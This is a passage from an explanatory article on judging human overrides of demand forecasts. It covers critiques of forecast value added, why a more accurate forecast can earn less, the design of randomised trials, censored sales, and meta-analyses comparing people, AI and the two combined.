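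Kesavan and colleagues take the remaining improvement as a sign of private information. That is reasonable for merchants who talk to suppliers, but meeting the condition doesn't prove that a planner has private information. Suppose half of a shop's items are on promotion, and the model is 20 units too low on those and exactly right on the rest. A planner who uses only the promotion calendar and adds 20 to each promoted item produces overrides with a variance of 100 and a covariance of −100, which easily meets the condition. To rule out this explanation, a company can first correct the model with the data it already holds and then check, on later weeks, whether the overrides still predict the remaining errors.

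### The case against forecast value added

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, Doherty (2024) accepts the method as a one-off check on overconfident planners but rejects it as a regular practice. He is head of communication at Lokad, a supply chain software company that favours automated decisions and would benefit if companies gave up manual overrides.

Doherty's main objection is that the method can't distinguish insight from luck. A marketing manager might raise the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and apple sales might then rise for some other reason. The override would score well even though the manager was wrong about the cause. He concludes that overrides are only lucky or unlucky tweaks.

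This is true only of a single override. Doherty quotes an example from Gilliland in which a forecast agreed in a meeting does worse than the alternative in 11 weeks out of 13. If the two were equally good and the weeks independent, a result at least that bad would happen about 1% of the time. A long record can therefore show that someone's changes help or harm more than chance would explain, though it can't confirm the reasons behind them. In Goodwin's experiment, described earlier, having to record a reason made forecasts more accurate, although Doherty thinks it would be misguided to ask people to justify their overrides.

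Doherty's point about manipulation is stronger. If a company judges departments by the value they add, each has a motive to change the forecast just to appear useful. Scores can also be distorted when departments revise the forecast in turn, as marketing, sales and operations do at his apple seller. To use invented numbers, suppose the statistical forecast is 10 apples, marketing raises it to 12, sales raises it to 15, operations cuts it to 11, and the company sells 11. If each department is scored by how much it reduces the error in the forecast it receives, marketing scores 0, sales scores −3 and operations scores +4. Yet the three together reduced the error by only 1, and most of operations' score came from undoing the change sales had made. A company can avoid this by asking each department for its change to the original model forecast and scoring the changes separately.

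In Doherty's story, operations also lowers the forecast because a sorting machine will be out of service. The outage limits supply but doesn't change what customers want, so it belongs in the plan rather than the forecast. Scoring the lowered forecast for accuracy gives operations credit for predicting a stoppage in its own work.

Five replies appeared in the same issue of Foresight, all with titles supporting the method. Jeff Baker called it the gold standard for collaborative forecasting, and Igor Gusakov wrote an "apologia" for it. The other three were Nicolas Vandeput's *How to Properly Leverage FVA*, Sologubova's *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable* (2024) and de Kok's *Using FVA the Right Way* (2024). About six months earlier, however, de Kok's *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (2023) had proposed changing the formula, the choice of error measure and the way the method separates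 different kinds of error.

In January 2025, Lokad hosted a debate between Baker and its chief executive, Joannes Vermorel. Baker argued that the method helps a company find the valuable items with large errors, which are the ones to examine, and that anyone who changes a forecast should state the assumptions behind the change. He said the statistical forecast stands if nobody in the meeting has new information. He blamed most of the criticism on companies that use the method badly. This partly answers Doherty, but a method that many companies misuse has a practical weakness even if its arithmetic is sound.

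Vermorel agreed that sales and marketing staff have useful knowledge but objected to their entering it as an override. If they instead tell a specialist about an event, he argued, the specialist can add it to the model, test it on past data immediately and keep it when the forecast next changes. Baker replied that some events do not repeat, so the company has no past cases to model and needs an expert's estimate. Both positions fit the evidence on collecting and correcting overrides, where software estimated the effects of common events well but had trouble with exceptional ones. A company can also use the procedure to test Vermorel's alternative, by comparing forecasts made with and without the added information.

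Forecast value added can also be calculated for quantile forecasts by replacing absolute error with pinball loss, if the system stores the quantiles from before and after an override. The critics' objection that it works only for single numbers is therefore weaker.

### Why a more accurate forecast can earn less

Doherty's other serious objection is that the method measures accuracy, while the company wants profit. The four drinks show how accuracy and profit can diverge. The table assumes the store stocks exactly the forecast amount, and gives the cost of the forecast errors when shortages are expensive and when surplus stock is expensive.

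| | Model forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 9.25 | 6.75 |
| Cost at $6 per unit short, $2 per unit left over | $182 | $82 |
| Cost at $2 per unit short, $6 per unit left over | $114 | $134 |

If shortages cost more than surplus, the overrides save $100. The lemonade contributes $20 of this even though its forecast value added is zero, because being 5 bottles over is cheaper than being 5 under. If surplus costs more, as it might for fresh juice, the same overrides cost the store $20 despite reducing the average error by 27%.

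A more accurate forecast can also leave the decision unchanged. In the first example, the iced tea order was the forecast plus a margin of 25 bottles, minus the 30 on the shelf, rounded up to full cases of 12. Any forecast from 90 to 101 bottles gives an order of eight cases. Raising the model's forecast from 80 to 95 increased the order from seven cases to eight, but a perfect forecast of 100 would also have led to an order of eight.

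The most accurate forecast may even be useless. Suppose a spare part sells one unit in each of three weeks out of ten and none in the others. Forecasting zero every week gives a mean absolute error of 0.3, while forecasting the true average, 0.3, gives an error of 0.42. A store that relied on the more accurate forecast would never stock the part. Vermorel used the same kind of case in the debate.

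In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated 48 demand scenarios for truck parts and fed forecasts from seven methods into an inventory model. They trained the methods on two years of data and calculated the costs in the third year. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 820,000 |
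| Random forest | 0.43 | 750,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 750,000 |
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 740,000 |

XGBoost and the random forest, which both combine many decision trees, had the same average error, but XGBoost cost 9% more. Croston's method, a simple method that separately forecasts how often a part sells and how many units sell at a time, had the lowest cost of all, though its error was 21% higher than XGBoost's. The exact ranking may not apply elsewhere, because every part had the same price and delivery time, and the stock rule assumed normally distributed demand, which doesn't suit parts that rarely sell. The costs therefore depend on how each forecast worked with an unsuitable rule, as they often would in a real company.

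Accuracy still has value. In the debate, Baker cited a survey of eight consumer goods companies by the Institute of Business Forecasting and Planning. It estimated the benefit of a 1% reduction in forecast error at $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue from less over-forecasting, and about $1 million from less under-forecasting. The sample is small, and even if the average is right, many individual improvements could earn nothing. According to Foresight, Johann Robette's simulations suggest that much of the effort companies put into improving forecasts is wasted. He and Alexandre Warembourg have since proposed sorting items by how much a better forecast would be worth.

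Lokad's *Show me the money* proposes a stricter test, in which a changed forecast adds value only if it changes a decision and increases the company's returns. To apply it, a company can run the model forecast and the final forecast through the same ordering rule and compare the costs. The company has to assume what a lost sale and a week of storage cost, and the result can depend on those assumptions. In the car-parts trial, overrides remained more profitable than automation in seven checks, which included raising and lowering storage costs, giving extreme results less weight, and leaving out the profit tied up in unsold stock.

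### Randomising items or planners

A company can use its log to compare the errors of the model's forecasts with those of the final forecasts, but it can act on only one forecast for each decision. To learn what it would have earned by acting on the other, it has to choose between them at random. To learn how a new screen or rule would change planners' behaviour, it has to assign the old and new versions at random.

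Randomising items gives a trial many observations. If profit per item has a standard deviation of 20 (in any unit), a trial with 1,000 items in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.5. Randomising should also make the groups similar at the start. In the car-parts trial, the researchers compared the groups on margin, markup, past inventory, supplier size and the share of growth products. None of the five differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the one for markup came close.

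When the same planner handles items in both groups, treating one item can affect another, which is called a spillover. Suppose a company lists the model's inputs on the review screen for half of a planner's items. Once she learns from the list that the model already includes promotions, she will probably stop adjusting forecasts for them in the other half too. Both groups improve, so the trial shows no difference between them.

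Spillover can also exaggerate a result. If a planner reviews only the 200 items in one group, she can spend twice as long on each as she could if she had to review all 400, so a large gain in the trial may shrink once she has the full list. Customers can also cause items to affect each other, because someone who can't find one brand buys another. As a check, Kesavan and colleagues left out items with complementary products, and overrides were still more profitable.

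*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how the design of a trial can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In one example, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw a computed risk score for defendants with even case numbers and none for those with odd numbers. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. In the paper's simplest model, the judge follows the scores only after they have appeared in more than a certain share of her cases.

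Suppose a planner starts to use a new tool's explanations only if more than 60% of her items have one. A trial that adds explanations to half of her items will find no effect, and the company will reject a tool that would have changed her work if it had covered all of them. Raji and Liu also model people who respond less as warnings increase and people who lose trust as they see more errors. These are mathematical models with a simulation based on the judge's cases, so they show what can go wrong with a trial but not how often it does.

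Randomising planners avoids most of these problems, provided the planners don't discuss their work with each other, but it makes the sample much smaller. If 24 planners are split into two equal groups and their average results have a standard deviation of 4, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 or more between the groups. Giving each planner more items hardly helps, because the differences between planners remain.

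Economists often combine the two designs, and Raji and Liu recommend doing so for decision aids. For example, a company could randomly assign planners to have the new screen for a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their items, then choose at random which items those are. If items without the screen do better when their planner has it for more of the other items, the company has found a spillover and can estimate its size.

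### When the forecast limits the sales

Trials of forecasts are hard to interpret because the forecast determines how much stock a store holds, which limits the sales used to judge the forecast. A forecast that is too low can look accurate because the store sells out and records no further sales, as in the earlier example of a planner who cut her forecast.

Leaving out the weeks when a store sold out, which is the usual remedy, can introduce another bias in a trial. Suppose demand is 80 in half of the weeks and 120 in the rest. The trial's first group forecasts 80 and stocks 90, while its second group forecasts 100 and stocks 130.

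| | Forecast of 80, stock of 90 | Forecast of 100, stock of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks left after excluding those that sold out | Only weeks with demand of 80 | All weeks |
| Recorded mean absolute error | 0 | 20 |
| True mean absolute error | 20 | 20 |
| True bias | −20 | 0 |

The exclusion removes every week in which the low forecast was wrong. An auditor can detect this by counting the weeks removed from each group. A better solution is to choose some items at random and stock enough of them to meet the higher of the two forecasts plus a generous margin. Their sales then come close to true demand, and the auditor can compare both forecasts with the same outcome. The surplus stock is part of the cost of the trial. For the other items, the company can compare profits, as long as it also estimates the sales each group lost.

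### Better than people, or better than both

A trial that compares planners with and without a model can show that the model helps them, but not that the company needs the planners, because the model might have done better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed all 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

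| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI help than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system that was right 73% of the time helped people with two tasks. At classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer it gave. The researchers suggest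 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

The −0.23 figure is not a reliable forecast of planners' own results. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, whereas a planner can move a forecast part of the way toward their own estimate. The results also varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination of people and AI, because the better of two measured scores tends to be too high by chance. If people and AI are each right 70% of the time and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the higher score will average 71.7%. A company can avoid this bias by choosing the better method on one set of weeks and comparing it with the combination on another.

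People in short experiments also have little chance to learn when an AI system fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies behind the 2024 result, examining whether participants found out how their decisions turned out. It also notes that combinations regularly outperform both the human and the AI alone when software statistically merges their independent judgements. This applies more to the averaging and correction methods discussed earlier than to an ordinary override.

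Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Those experiments may differ from the rest, and the agents may have made mistakes that the researchers' small manual checks missed. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little direct evidence about demand forecasts.

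In experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, the combination compared more favorably both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers had not found a significant effect in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The association may have other causes, but it fits the evidence on overrides, where planners were good at noticing events and software was good at estimating their effects.

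Demand planning has an advantage over most of these experiments because the system already stores the model's unadjusted forecast. It usually doesn't store the planner's own first estimate, but if the company collects these estimates for a sample of items, as suggested earlier for measuring weight on advice, it can compare the final forecast with both the model's forecast and the planner's estimate.
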